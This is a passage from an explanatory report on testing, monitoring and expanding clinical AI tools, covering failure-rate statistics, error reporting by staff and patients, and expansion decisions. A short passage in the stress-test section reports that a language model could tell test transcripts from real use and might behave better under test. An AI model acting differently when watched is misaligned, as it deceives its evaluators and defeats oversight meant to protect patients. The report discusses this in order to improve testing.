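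Suppose a deployer would accept a failure rate of 0.5% but not 2%, and will tolerate a 5% chance of error in each direction. It keeps a running score, which is the probability of the results so far at a 2% failure rate divided by their probability at a 0.5% rate. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 4, because a failure is four times as likely at 2% as at 0.5%. Each clean case multiplies it by 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985, because a clean case is slightly less likely at 2%. The deployer stops testing and decides in favor of 2% if the score reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19, or in favor of 0.5% if it falls to 1/19.

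| Failures so far | Clean cases needed to favor 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 194 |
| 1 | 286 |
| 2 | 377 |

Each failure therefore adds about 91 clean cases to the requirement. Two failures at the very start bring the score to 16, not quite enough to stop the test. A third brings it to 64, and the test ends in favor of the higher rate. It would end the same way if the three failures were spread over the first 80 cases or so.

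The test's main advantage is speed. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, it takes roughly 330 cases on average, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates would need more than 500. However, it only chooses between two rates. After 194 cases without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5%, so the deployer can reasonably prefer 0.5% to 2% but hasn't shown that the rate is 0.5%. If the true rate is 1%, the test could favor either rate. The deployer also has to set both rates beforehand, ideally along with the thresholds for expansion.

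### Why unplanned looks mislead

People often apply an ordinary test over and over as results come in, and stop when they like the answer. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows what this does in a trial of two treatments that are in fact equally good:

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false difference at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
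| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Each look is another opportunity for chance to produce a striking result, and with enough looks one is certain to appear.

In an AI pilot, the more tempting mistake is to wait for a good streak. A system that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through its first 300 cases without a failure, which is the risk the rule of three allows for. But suppose the team adjusts something after every failure, the adjustments don't help, and the team restarts its count each time. Over 3,000 cases, the chance of at least one run of 300 without a failure is about 80%. After such a run, the team would probably conclude, wrongly, that the failure rate is below 1%.

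A team can justifiably start a new count after a real repair, but a run of cases without failures could also be luck. The team should at least report the earlier cases and test the changed system on the ones that failed.

In 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants because of worries about deaths, and newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. People had looked at the results only after they seemed bad. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, applied seven statistical tests to all 371 transplants since 1986, using a 15% death rate as the benchmark. By the end of the series, three tests indicated that deaths were too high and four did not. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every operation, would have had a 17% chance of a false alarm at some point, compared with 5% for Wald's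 test.

They also concluded that nobody can calculate the chance of a false alarm if people decide to test, and choose the test, after seeing poor results. Planning in advance when to look at the results avoids this problem. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, recommends writing the planned looks into the protocol. Staff should still investigate a dangerous error immediately, regardless of the statistics or when the next look is planned.

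### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A deployer that has already found some failures may care less about the overall failure rate than about the failure modes it hasn't seen, because it can't plan for them.

Biologists use a method from the 1950s, the *Good–Turing estimate*, to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. They divide the number of species they have seen exactly once by the number of animals they have caught. The same calculation can be applied to an AI system's errors. If a hospital has reviewed 500 drafted notes and ten kinds of error have each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next note contains a new kind of error is about 10/500, or 2%. If every kind of error has appeared several times, there are probably few common ones left to find.

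In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a version that gives an upper limit and stays valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents and sorted the agents' failures into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. This is a lot of testing for a fairly weak assurance, though coding agents can fail in more ways than a system that picks acne creams.

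Their results also show that using an imperfect automated labeler for most of the checking cut the number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method treats all new failures alike, so it could report a low chance of a new failure even when a failure not yet seen would be fatal.

### When later cases differ from early ones

All of these calculations treat the early cases as a fair sample of the later ones. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because pilots often start with easy cases and keen users. Kaur shows that, in principle, a test with no failures puts no limit on the live failure rate if every failure involves a kind of case that is rare in testing and common in live use. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no final failures in 604 cases of AI translating written descriptions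 into engineering models. It puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but explicitly limits this estimate to the mix of cases and models in the test.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations from before a release, had the new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehavior with the rate after release. Among kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this replay correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time on the kinds that both methods covered.

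In its worst error, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator problem per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. With an error of this size, a deployer might plan for 10 failures and get about 200. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test setup and the live product, not from changes in what people asked. This is mildly encouraging for hospitals, because a silent trial on live cases uses the real setup.

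#### Sampling hard cases

One way to find rare failures without reviewing more cases is to include more of the hard ones. Suppose that 2% of a clinic's patients take more than ten medicines, and that a prescribing system makes a serious mistake for 1% of them and never for anyone else. A random sample of 1,000 patients will include about 20 from this group, and has an 18% chance of including at least one mistake. If reviewers instead take 500 patients from the group and 500 from everyone else, the chance is over 99%.

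They would typically find about five mistakes in 1,000 cases, or 0.5%. This would greatly overstate the rate for the clinic as a whole, so they have to weight each group's rate by its real share of patients: 0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.02%, or 20 mistakes per 100,000 patients. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the same correction for existing collections of test cases, which seldom match the mix in real use. The correction works only if the deployer knows how common each kind of case is.

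Hard-case sampling helps reviewers find failures where someone suspects them, but makes it harder to rule out failures elsewhere. The reviewers have now seen only 500 ordinary patients, so their limit for that group is 0.6%, compared with about 0.3% from the random sample. This tradeoff may partly explain why the difficult prompts did poorly in OpenAI's comparison, since they came from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues still propose sampling of this kind for very rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million.

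#### Stress tests

A stress test tries to make the system fail, which Kaur's analysis shows can be much more efficient than waiting for a failure. Suppose a team of experts has an attack that would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because only 10% of unsafe systems would survive it, compared with 90% of safe ones. Getting equally strong evidence that a failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 ordinary cases without a failure.

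These percentages are invented, and a real team would have to measure them. It could estimate the first by attacking a system it knows is unsafe, such as an old version with a documented fault. The second matters just as much, because an attack that breaks nearly every system reveals little about any one of them. Kaur also warns against counting an expert's hundred attempts as a hundred cases, since they form a single trial in which each attempt builds on the last.

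Another difficulty is that a language model may behave better in tests than it does with patients if it can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, and misjudged only about 5% of real conversations.

#### Using earlier evidence

The rule of three doesn't use anything known before the first case. Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed beforehand, and update it as results arrive. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the first 167 patients to receive a new one have no reactions. The rule of three gives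 an upper limit of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior in which the new dye's risk is probably similar to the old one's, with a 95% chance of being below 0.75%, and the upper limit falls to 0.11%.

This is a big improvement for no extra patients, but it deserves some suspicion. Winkler and colleagues use a prior that implies a better than even chance that the new dye's risk is below one in 100 million, which few radiologists would believe. A less extreme prior with the same average gives a limit of about 0.36%. They acknowledge this sensitivity and show that, in their example, no prior with that average pushes the limit above 0.4%. For a deployer, the method makes most sense when the earlier evidence comes from a similar setting, such as results for the same software at a similar hospital. It is riskier when the prior comes from the vendor's marketing material.

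### Comparing with people

A failure rate is easier to judge next to the rate for whoever does the work now. In Thailand, the eye-screening system's miss rate of about 9% compares well with the specialists' 15%. That human rate, if known, also indicates how many cases the deployer needs. Doctors would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show, by the rule of three, that the new dye is no riskier than the old one, whose reaction rate is 0.15%. Even if the two dyes were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of no reactions among the first 167 patients.

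If some failures would happen with or without the AI system, an organization needs to compare failure rates rather than wait for a run of cases with no failures. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if 1,250 patients received the drug and none developed liver problems, the risk would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But some patients could be expected to develop liver problems whatever painkiller they received, so the study added comparison groups.

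Comparing two failure rates usually takes more cases than setting an upper limit on one. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A hospital that wants to show that its software makes half as many mistakes as its staff would need a similar number of cases from each.

The human rate can also be hard to find. Poloniecki and colleagues had trouble establishing the national death rate even for heart transplants. They found published and unpublished figures ranging from 9% to 12.3%, and used a benchmark of 15%. Few hospitals will have figures as good for the errors in their doctors' notes. A deployer can collect its own figure during the silent trial, while staff still do the work unaided, by asking reviewers to grade the staff's answers and the software's without knowing which are which.

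## How failures noticed by staff and patients reach decision-makers

Once a deployer relaxes its review, nobody systematically checks most of the system's output. The deployer then learns about failures largely from people who happen to notice them. Those people usually can't change the system themselves, so what they know has to reach someone who can, and much of it never does.

### One wrong drug in a note

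Suppose an AI tool drafts a clinic note listing a blood thinner the patient has never taken, and the doctor signs it without noticing. A week later, a nurse preparing the patient for a minor procedure asks about the drug, and the patient says she doesn't take it. Nobody is harmed, so this is a near miss. The people who could prevent a repeat are the clinician in charge of the tool and the vendor's engineers, but they weren't present when the error was discovered.

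A nurse who finds a mistake in a doctor's note may not realize that software made it, because the note has the doctor's name at the bottom and she may not know that the clinic uses a drafting tool. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a paper based on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, warns that users don't always know which AI tools are part of their work, and that staff may fail to report AI errors or attribute them to something else. Even people whose job is to track errors seem unsure. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, released a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, when it announced in August that it would collect reports of AI errors. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35%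 didn't know. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

If the nurse suspects the tool, she may delete the drug and continue the procedure without reporting it. If she files a report, she may describe a wrong medication list without mentioning the tool. The safety office would then group it with other documentation errors, where ten reports about the same tool could look like separate mistakes by ten careless doctors. A report that names the tool can still sit in a queue because the doctors think it belongs to the IT department and the IT department thinks it belongs to the vendor. Joyce and colleagues say that clear accountability for each tool is often lacking.

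### Nurses who fix problems themselves

The best evidence on quick fixes comes from a hospital study that didn't involve AI. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) is based on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. Tucker and Edmondson chose eight of the hospitals for their excellent nursing, so an average hospital might do worse.

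The researchers saw 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing, late, wrong or broken, or too many people needed her at once. The other 28 were errors, tasks that someone did wrongly or didn't need to do. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and did nothing more about it. For example, one nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. She said she usually brought back several sets so her colleagues would have some too, which may have left the other unit short.

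Nurses called attention to only 7% of the problems, although Tucker and Edmondson counted almost any attempt to do so, including mentioning the problem to a manager. PSQH's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, which summarizes an earlier paper on this research, reports that only one case led to a change that made the problem less likely to recur.

Nine of the ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average, so laziness doesn't explain why problems went unreported. Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals generally consider good. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for whatever goes wrong in front of them. Efficient staffing leaves them no spare time. And hospitals had "empowered" nursing units to run themselves, so managers were seldom around to hear about a problem. Seventy percent of the nurses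 interviewed thought their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own.

Nurses also found fixing things satisfying. According to Harvard (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around problems but rarely addressed their causes. This is unfortunate for an organization deploying AI, because experienced staff are probably the most likely to notice odd output.

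Users of AI tools may be even less inclined to tell anyone about a failure, because correcting a drafted note takes a few keystrokes, which is easier than walking to another unit for linen. The 7% figure also applies mainly to failures that people could hardly miss, such as having no sheets. Tucker and Edmondson point out that people don't know about their own errors while they are making them, so a doctor who doesn't notice an error in a note before signing it won't know to report it.

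Most of Tucker and Edmondson's proposals concern managers, who they say should be on the ward for part of every shift, admit their own mistakes and act on what they hear. One nurse said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." Tucker and Edmondson also think hospitals should value what they call the "noisy complainer," who fixes the immediate problem and then tells both the manager and the department responsible. They did not test any of these proposals.

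### Surgical teams that spoke up

A study of heart surgery suggests what makes people more willing to speak up. In the late 1990s, hospitals were adopting a less invasive technique in which the surgeon blocked the aorta with a balloon threaded into it instead of a clamp. The surgeon could not see or feel the balloon, so had to rely on colleagues to read the monitors and say when something was wrong. *Learning new technical and interpersonal routines in operating room teams* (Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano, 2000) explains that teams had to relearn how to work together because the conventional operation had very precise routines.

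Their main paper appeared in 2001, and Psych Safety's *Disrupted Routines* summarizes it. The researchers held 165 interviews at 16 hospitals and ranked the hospitals by how well the technique had taken hold, using data on all 669 operations from the first six months. They then compared the seven most successful hospitals with the seven least successful:

| | Most successful seven | Least successful seven |
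|---|---|---|
| Team members felt safe speaking up during early operations | 7 | 2 |
| The surgeon actively coached the team | 7 | 1 |

In six of the seven most successful hospitals, team members remembered the surgeon saying he needed to hear from them. Successful teams also practiced together beforehand and reviewed their cases afterward. A hospital's size, resources, academic status and support from senior management made no apparent difference, although all 16 had excellent heart surgery departments and may have been too similar for a difference to show. Keeping the same people on the team didn't seem to help either, which surprised the researchers.

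The contrast is striking for such a small study, but the researchers ran no statistical tests and called their ideas speculative. They used interviews to judge how safe people felt, and people on a successful team may remember it as friendlier than it was. The ranking also measured how well the technique caught on, not how many failures each team discovered. Still, a deployer can easily copy the surgeons. The doctor leading a pilot could ask the nurses at the end of each shift what the system got wrong that day, which is easier to answer than a general invitation to raise concerns.

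### Why patients seldom report AI errors

Patients and their families often notice harm early, since they know what drugs the patient takes and can see when the patient is getting worse. But Joyce and colleagues note that hospital AI tools are largely invisible to patients and families. The patient in the example can tell the nurse that she doesn't take a blood thinner, but she can't know that software added it to her record. If a sepsis alert doesn't go off, the family may complain that nobody came for three hours, and the hospital would probably treat this as a complaint about staffing.

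So the hospital, rather than the patient, has to connect a complaint to an AI tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every AI tool in use, with its purpose, intended users and the person accountable for it. Someone handling the family's complaint could then look up which tools that ward was using. The hospital could also use the inventory to tell patients which tools it has.

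Some patients are in a better position to report failures. The acne patients in Utah, for example, know that an AI system is choosing their treatment, and the company asks them every week how it is going. But even a well-informed patient can't report that an alert failed to go off unless someone later discovers the failure.

### Duke Health's reporting system

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has built reporting of AI errors into the safety reporting it already had. Joyce and colleagues describe the process, and Economou works in the Duke program that runs it. It goes roughly like this:

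1. A staff member files an ordinary patient safety report, which includes a flag for AI involvement.
2. The flag brings a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team into the usual review. They work with two named owners of the tool, one responsible for its clinical use and one for the model.
3. The clinical reviewer records what happened, how serious it was, the cause and the steps to take, even if nobody was harmed.
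4. The owners make the changes. Serious cases also go to the leaders of AI governance.

The flag is useful because staff don't have to learn a second reporting system or decide which one an error belongs in. It doesn't help if the person filing the report doesn't know that AI was involved. Duke therefore trains users on a tool's known risks before they start using it. Some other health systems have a specialist review every safety report that might involve an AI tool, which could catch the wrong drug in the note even if the nurse blamed the doctor.

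Duke also keeps a separate log for concerns that aren't safety events, such as a tool that is awkward to use, seems unfair to some patients or doesn't fit the work. A nurse who finds an alert on a screen she opens only at the end of her shift may not consider this a safety event, but it is a failure mode. Joyce and colleagues suggest an even easier option for all health systems, a thumbs-down button next to the output. Clicking it takes a second, so someone who would otherwise correct the draft and move on may use it. A click gives less information than a report, so the deployer would need to save the output and review it later.

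Near misses are worth recording because they happen more often than harm and can have the same causes. If one in 20 wrong drug entries led to an injury (an invented figure), a hospital that investigated only injuries would, on average, miss 19 warnings before the first one. Trivial reports could overwhelm staff, which is one reason to record severity and look for repeated patterns instead of investigating every case at length.

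Each tool needs a named owner, even if it comes from a vendor, so some health systems give the technical role to someone in the IT department. When an owner changes jobs, the hospital has to name a new one. Owners also need to know what they are allowed to do. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, wants hospitals to settle this before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding the tool in the moment, suspending it across a unit and deciding that it is safe to turn back on. A nurse can reasonably have the power to override a tool without the other two powers.

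Duke's dashboards show leaders how often AI problems come up, adjusted for volume, and break them down by tool, location and severity. The severity categories separate harm, harm that staff reduced, and near misses. Joyce and colleagues don't say how many reports the system has received or how many tools Duke has changed as a result.

### Learning from other organizations

A single hospital may not see a rare failure often enough to recognize it. If a tool makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 cases and a hospital uses it 2,000 times a year, the hospital will see the mistake about once every five years. Fifty such hospitals would together see it about ten times a year, but they could recognize the pattern only if they shared their reports.

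One way to report a failure is through ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical devices since 1972 and now explicitly covers AI. Reporting is free and confidential, and near misses count. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. This may encourage people to report again, since the nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied gave up when nobody responded. If ECRI finds a safety risk, it issues a hazard report to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators.

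By November 2026, ECRI had begun receiving reports about AI, according to Health Data Management. ECRI also had a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, though Schabacker gave no timetable. It is too early to tell whether hospitals will send enough reports to reveal patterns.

Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that doesn't rely on complaints to detect problems. Participating organizations automatically send it outcome data from certain types of AI tools, and the college combines the data and reports back to each organization. With the combined data, the college can spot a decline in performance sooner than a hospital looking only at its own cases. The registry could reveal failures that no individual would notice, but only for the tools and outcomes it covers. It would probably miss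 a problem such as an alert appearing on the wrong screen.

Joyce and colleagues also want lawmakers to consider legal protection for organizations that share safety information. Without it, a hospital may worry that telling others about an error will help someone sue it.

### Gaps in the FDA's device reports

The United States has a national database of medical device problems, called MAUDE, but it works poorly for AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Clinicians and patients may report problems but don't have to. Many tools that write notes fall outside the FDA's authority, so the wrong drug in the example might never enter the database.

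Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them bad products, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people used each device.

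Many reports also lack basic facts, more often than reports on devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

A report on an AI failure has a serious gap if it doesn't say where the problem happened, because a model can work well at one hospital and badly at another. Without that information, other hospitals can't tell whether they resemble the one where the problem happened.

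The categories can also mislead. The database recorded two deaths, but neither report indicated that the glucose monitor was responsible. In another case, a heart test wrongly came back negative and the patient later needed urgent care, but the manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. A hospital comparing products by number of reports would have considered one heart-rate monitoring system very safe because it had only two, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

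Some failures can't appear in reports about individual patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, although only 30 of them have it. Someone would have to look at all 100 results together to see the error, because any one healthy patient could be among the 20% expected not to have the disease.

AI reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases around the world and found that most don't label devices as AI. So researchers have to put together their own list of products and search for each one, sometimes under different names in different countries. The FDA keeps a list of AI devices, but Ong and colleagues say its criteria are unclear.

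Some of these problems also affect ordinary devices. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, on a treatment for irregular heartbeats, notes that MAUDE misses many events and doesn't record how many procedures doctors performed. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them once they are on the market.

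For now, the FDA's records may be more useful for screening products before purchase. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 903 authorized devices and found that recalls were more likely for those without public information on supporting clinical studies. This doesn't prove that better studies prevent recalls, but a buyer can easily check whether a product has such information.

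### What a count of reports measures

A deployer may receive few reports because its AI system works well or because staff don't report the failures they notice. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Amy Edmondson*, Edmondson's early hospital research suggested that stronger teams were more willing to report errors but didn't necessarily make more of them. TechTarget (2026) says that ECRI blames underreporting on complicated reporting systems and on workplaces where staff don't feel safe speaking up.

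The number of reports is roughly the number of errors, times the share that staff notice, times the share of those that they report. Suppose that two clinics each use the same kind of note-writing tool for 10,000 visits:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error | 200 | 100 |
| Errors that staff notice | 100 | 60 |
| Share of noticed errors that staff report | 7% | 30% |
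| Reports | 7 | 18 |

Clinic A has twice as many errors as the other clinic but fewer than half as many reports. Adjusting for volume, as Duke does, wouldn't help because both clinics have the same number of visits. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Reports may rise after a training session because staff have learned what to look for, or fall because they have stopped expecting a reply. If managers treat a low count as a success, staff have another reason not to report errors.

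Reports are better for discovering failure modes than for measuring how common they are, because they depend on people's willingness to report. Two reports of undelivered emergency alerts are enough to justify an investigation. To estimate the rate, the deployer needs a source that doesn't depend on reporting, such as a random sample of cases.

The sample also lets the clinic estimate how many errors go unreported. If reviewers at clinic A checked 500 of the 10,000 notes and found 10 serious errors, the clinic could estimate that there were about 200 in total, so its seven reports would cover about 3.5% of them. Ten errors is a small number, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%, and lower still if the reviewers missed some. Even at 7%, most errors would have gone unreported, so having only seven reports would be little reassurance.

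## Deciding whether to expand

At the end of a pilot, a deployer has to decide whether more people should use the tool, usually based on some error counts, a few incident reports and a lot of opinions. The deployer may expand its use without enough evidence, because the people who ran the pilot generally want it to continue and the easiest numbers to collect are about how much users like the tool.

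### What to settle beforehand

As with a silent trial, the deployer should write down before the stage begins what it will measure, which thresholds would justify expansion, who will decide and when, and what would make it stop using the system immediately.

The thresholds should depend on how much damage an error can do. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that identifies structures during gallbladder surgery, recommends requiring stronger evidence as the software's output gets closer to an irreversible act by the surgeon. It also recommends separately measuring the software's accuracy, how surgeons use it, the course of the operation and the patient's health. Major bile duct injuries are rare, so a pilot could show good accuracy and smoother operations without revealing whether fewer patients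 get hurt.

The deployer also needs a rule for missing evidence. Without one, gaps tend to favor expansion, because nobody has found a problem. Under *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who are uncertain whether a tool could do significant harm rate it high risk, just as they would if they thought it could, and the person who wants the tool has to find the evidence.

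That person should present the results but is a poor choice of sole judge. A committee can make the expansion decision, as long as someone on duty can switch the tool off without waiting for it to meet. The committee has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Expand | The results meet every criterion | More people or sites get the tool, and monitoring continues |
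| Hold | Nothing calls for stopping, but the evidence falls short | Current users continue while the deployer collects specific evidence by a set date |
| Change | The deployer has found a failure mode that it can repair or avoid | The deployer tests the changed system before expanding |
| Stop | Errors reach the stop threshold, or more work seems unlikely to help | Staff go back to the previous method |

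In practice a committee may combine two of these, for example by holding at the current size while the vendor makes a repair.

### Stronger and weaker evidence

An error rate is much more useful with its upper confidence limit. Three errors in 600 cases and 30 in 6,000 are the same rate, but only the larger sample rules out a true rate of 1%. Ten errors caused by one faulty data field may be less worrying than three that nobody can explain, because the deployer can fix the field. It is also a good sign if reviewers seldom find a new kind of error as they read more cases.

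Some failures will remain undiscovered, so the deployer needs evidence that staff can manage without the tool. It can switch the tool off for a morning, after warning staff, and see whether the work gets done. An untested fallback plan is weak evidence, since staff may be out of practice or the old forms may have disappeared.

Results from a second site are most informative if its patients and routines differ from the first site's, because they then test whether the earlier findings carry over, which they often don't for sepsis models. Results from a similar clinic mainly add cases. In either case, the results support only the kind of claim the study was designed to test. Good accuracy at a second hospital, for instance, doesn't establish that patients at either hospital are better off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* warns that people often cite studies of very different designs as though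 they all supported the same conclusions about deployment.

Adoption, satisfaction, time saved and a lack of complaints are weaker reasons to expand, because a tool can do well on all four while making dangerous mistakes. For example, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that an AI voice agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two thirds in a pilot. The institute is now extending it to all eight of its North Carolina locations. That drop could free up a lot of nursing time, but the share would also fall if the agent kept some patients with urgent symptoms from reaching a nurse. A deployer would therefore need to check a sample of the calls the agent handled.

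These weaker signals are more convincing when they are negative. If only a fifth of clinicians still use a tool after three months, the deployer has a good reason not to buy more licenses, however accurate the tool is.

### An invented decision about a note-writing tool

Suppose a health system tries a note-writing tool with 40 clinicians at a family medicine clinic. Near the end of the pilot, it adds a few clinicians at a second clinic, where many patients need an interpreter. If the pilot goes well, 400 more clinicians will get the tool.

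The first clinic produces 24,000 notes with the tool in 12 weeks. Reviewers compare a random sample of 600 signed notes with recordings of the visits and look for serious errors, meaning those that could change a patient's treatment. Before the pilot began, the health system wrote down its criteria and agreed to stop if the sample contained 12 or more serious errors, or if any error badly harmed a patient.

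| Measure | Needed to expand | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in signed notes, first clinic | 95% upper limit below 1% | 3 in 600 (0.5%), upper limit 1.3% | No |
| Chance that the next note contains a new kind of error | Below 1% | 5 kinds seen exactly once in 600 notes, or 0.8% | Yes |
| Cause of any serious error that recurs | Identified | Identified | Yes |
| Notes finished the same day with the tool switched off | At least 90% | 94% | Yes |
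| Serious errors at the second clinic | At least 300 notes checked, upper limit below 2% | 2 in 60, upper limit about 10% | No |

About 85% of the clinicians use the tool on most days, they rate it 9 out of 10, and each saves around 20 minutes a day. Nobody has filed a safety report.

The committee should hold off on expanding. Another 400 clinicians would write about 20,000 notes a week, of which 100 would contain serious errors at the measured rate of 0.5%, or 260 at the upper limit. The lack of safety reports should not reassure the committee. If 0.5% of the 24,000 notes contained a serious error, clinicians reported none of about 120 such notes.

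The saved drafts are another reason for caution. Of the 600 drafts behind the sampled notes, 15 had a serious error, and clinicians corrected 12 of these before signing. If the next group of clinicians read less carefully and caught only half of the serious errors, the share of signed notes with a serious error would rise from 0.5% to about 1.25%, even if the software stayed the same.

Two of the three errors at the first clinic came from visits where a relative spoke for the patient, and both errors at the second clinic came from visits with an interpreter. The tool apparently mixes up speakers when more than two people are in the room, so a husband's blood thinner can end up on his wife's medication list.

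Someone at the meeting will probably suggest leaving out the visits that included a third person. Suppose these made up 60 of the 600 sampled visits at the first clinic, and the other 540 had one serious error. The upper limit on the serious error rate for those 540 would be about 0.9%, which meets the criterion. The suggestion is reasonable, but the committee would be choosing which notes to exclude after seeing where the errors were, so it should test the exclusion on new notes before relying on it.

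The committee therefore lets current users keep the tool but tells them to switch it off when a third person is present. It asks the vendor to fix the tool and schedules a new decision for ten weeks later. Reviewers will check the repaired version separately, and the earlier 600 notes won't count toward its error rate.

The committee also has to choose the size of the next sample. The tool would meet the 1% criterion with at most one serious error in 600 notes, or at most six in 1,200. If the repair halves the true rate to 0.25%, the tool has about a 56% chance of passing with 600 notes and a 97% chance with 1,200, so the larger sample is probably worth the extra reviewing. The second clinic needs its own sample of at least 300 notes.

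The record of the decision should include the software version, the results, the reasons for holding and any disagreement. It should also specify what would change the committee's mind, because otherwise a hold can go on indefinitely.

### Three published schemes

A hospital can start from an existing process such as FAIR-AI, which comes from Advocate Health, a large health system in the American Southeast and Midwest. Wells and colleagues based it on a literature review, interviews with 23 leaders, developers, clinicians and patients, and a half-day workshop with 33 participants.

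A leader who wants a tool first fills in a form that covers the problem it should solve, the expected benefits and the worst that could happen. A data scientist then works through ten screening questions. If none raises a concern, the tool is low risk and skips the longer review. Otherwise, the data scientist and the leader answer up to 16 more questions, and a single high-risk answer makes the tool high risk. It then goes to a committee, which can let it proceed under high-risk conditions, limit it to a pilot or research study, or reject it.

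One of the questions is whether the tool records people. Read literally, FAIR-AI would rate the note-writing tool in the example as high risk for this reason alone. That rating only sends the tool to the committee, which can approve it, so it is less strict than it may seem for such a common tool. About half of the tools reviewed so far have been low risk, so the screening spares the committee a lot of work. Wells and colleagues also found that many tools lacked enough evidence and needed a pilot or more research first.

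The second scheme borrows the four phases of drug trials. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe it, and credit it to You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues:

| Phase | What the deployer does |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Tests the system on past records or silently, with no influence on care |
| 2. Efficacy | Runs it on live data with few or no staff seeing the output, and plans who will act on it |
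| 3. Effectiveness | Uses it in several settings and compares it with usual care |
| 4. Monitoring | Watches for drift and harm, then updates or withdraws the system if necessary |

The comparison with usual care in phase 3 is probably the scheme's most useful requirement, since many pilots skip it. The order of the phases is also familiar to doctors. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) had already drawn a similar analogy to drug trials and pointed out differences between AI and drugs. A vendor can update software halfway through phase 3, whereas a drug stays the same from one phase to the next. Drug companies also need a regulator's permission to sell a drug after their trials. Anbil and Khot note that American hospitals can deploy models they built themselves without FDA certification, so the hospital often decides whether its own project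 has passed.

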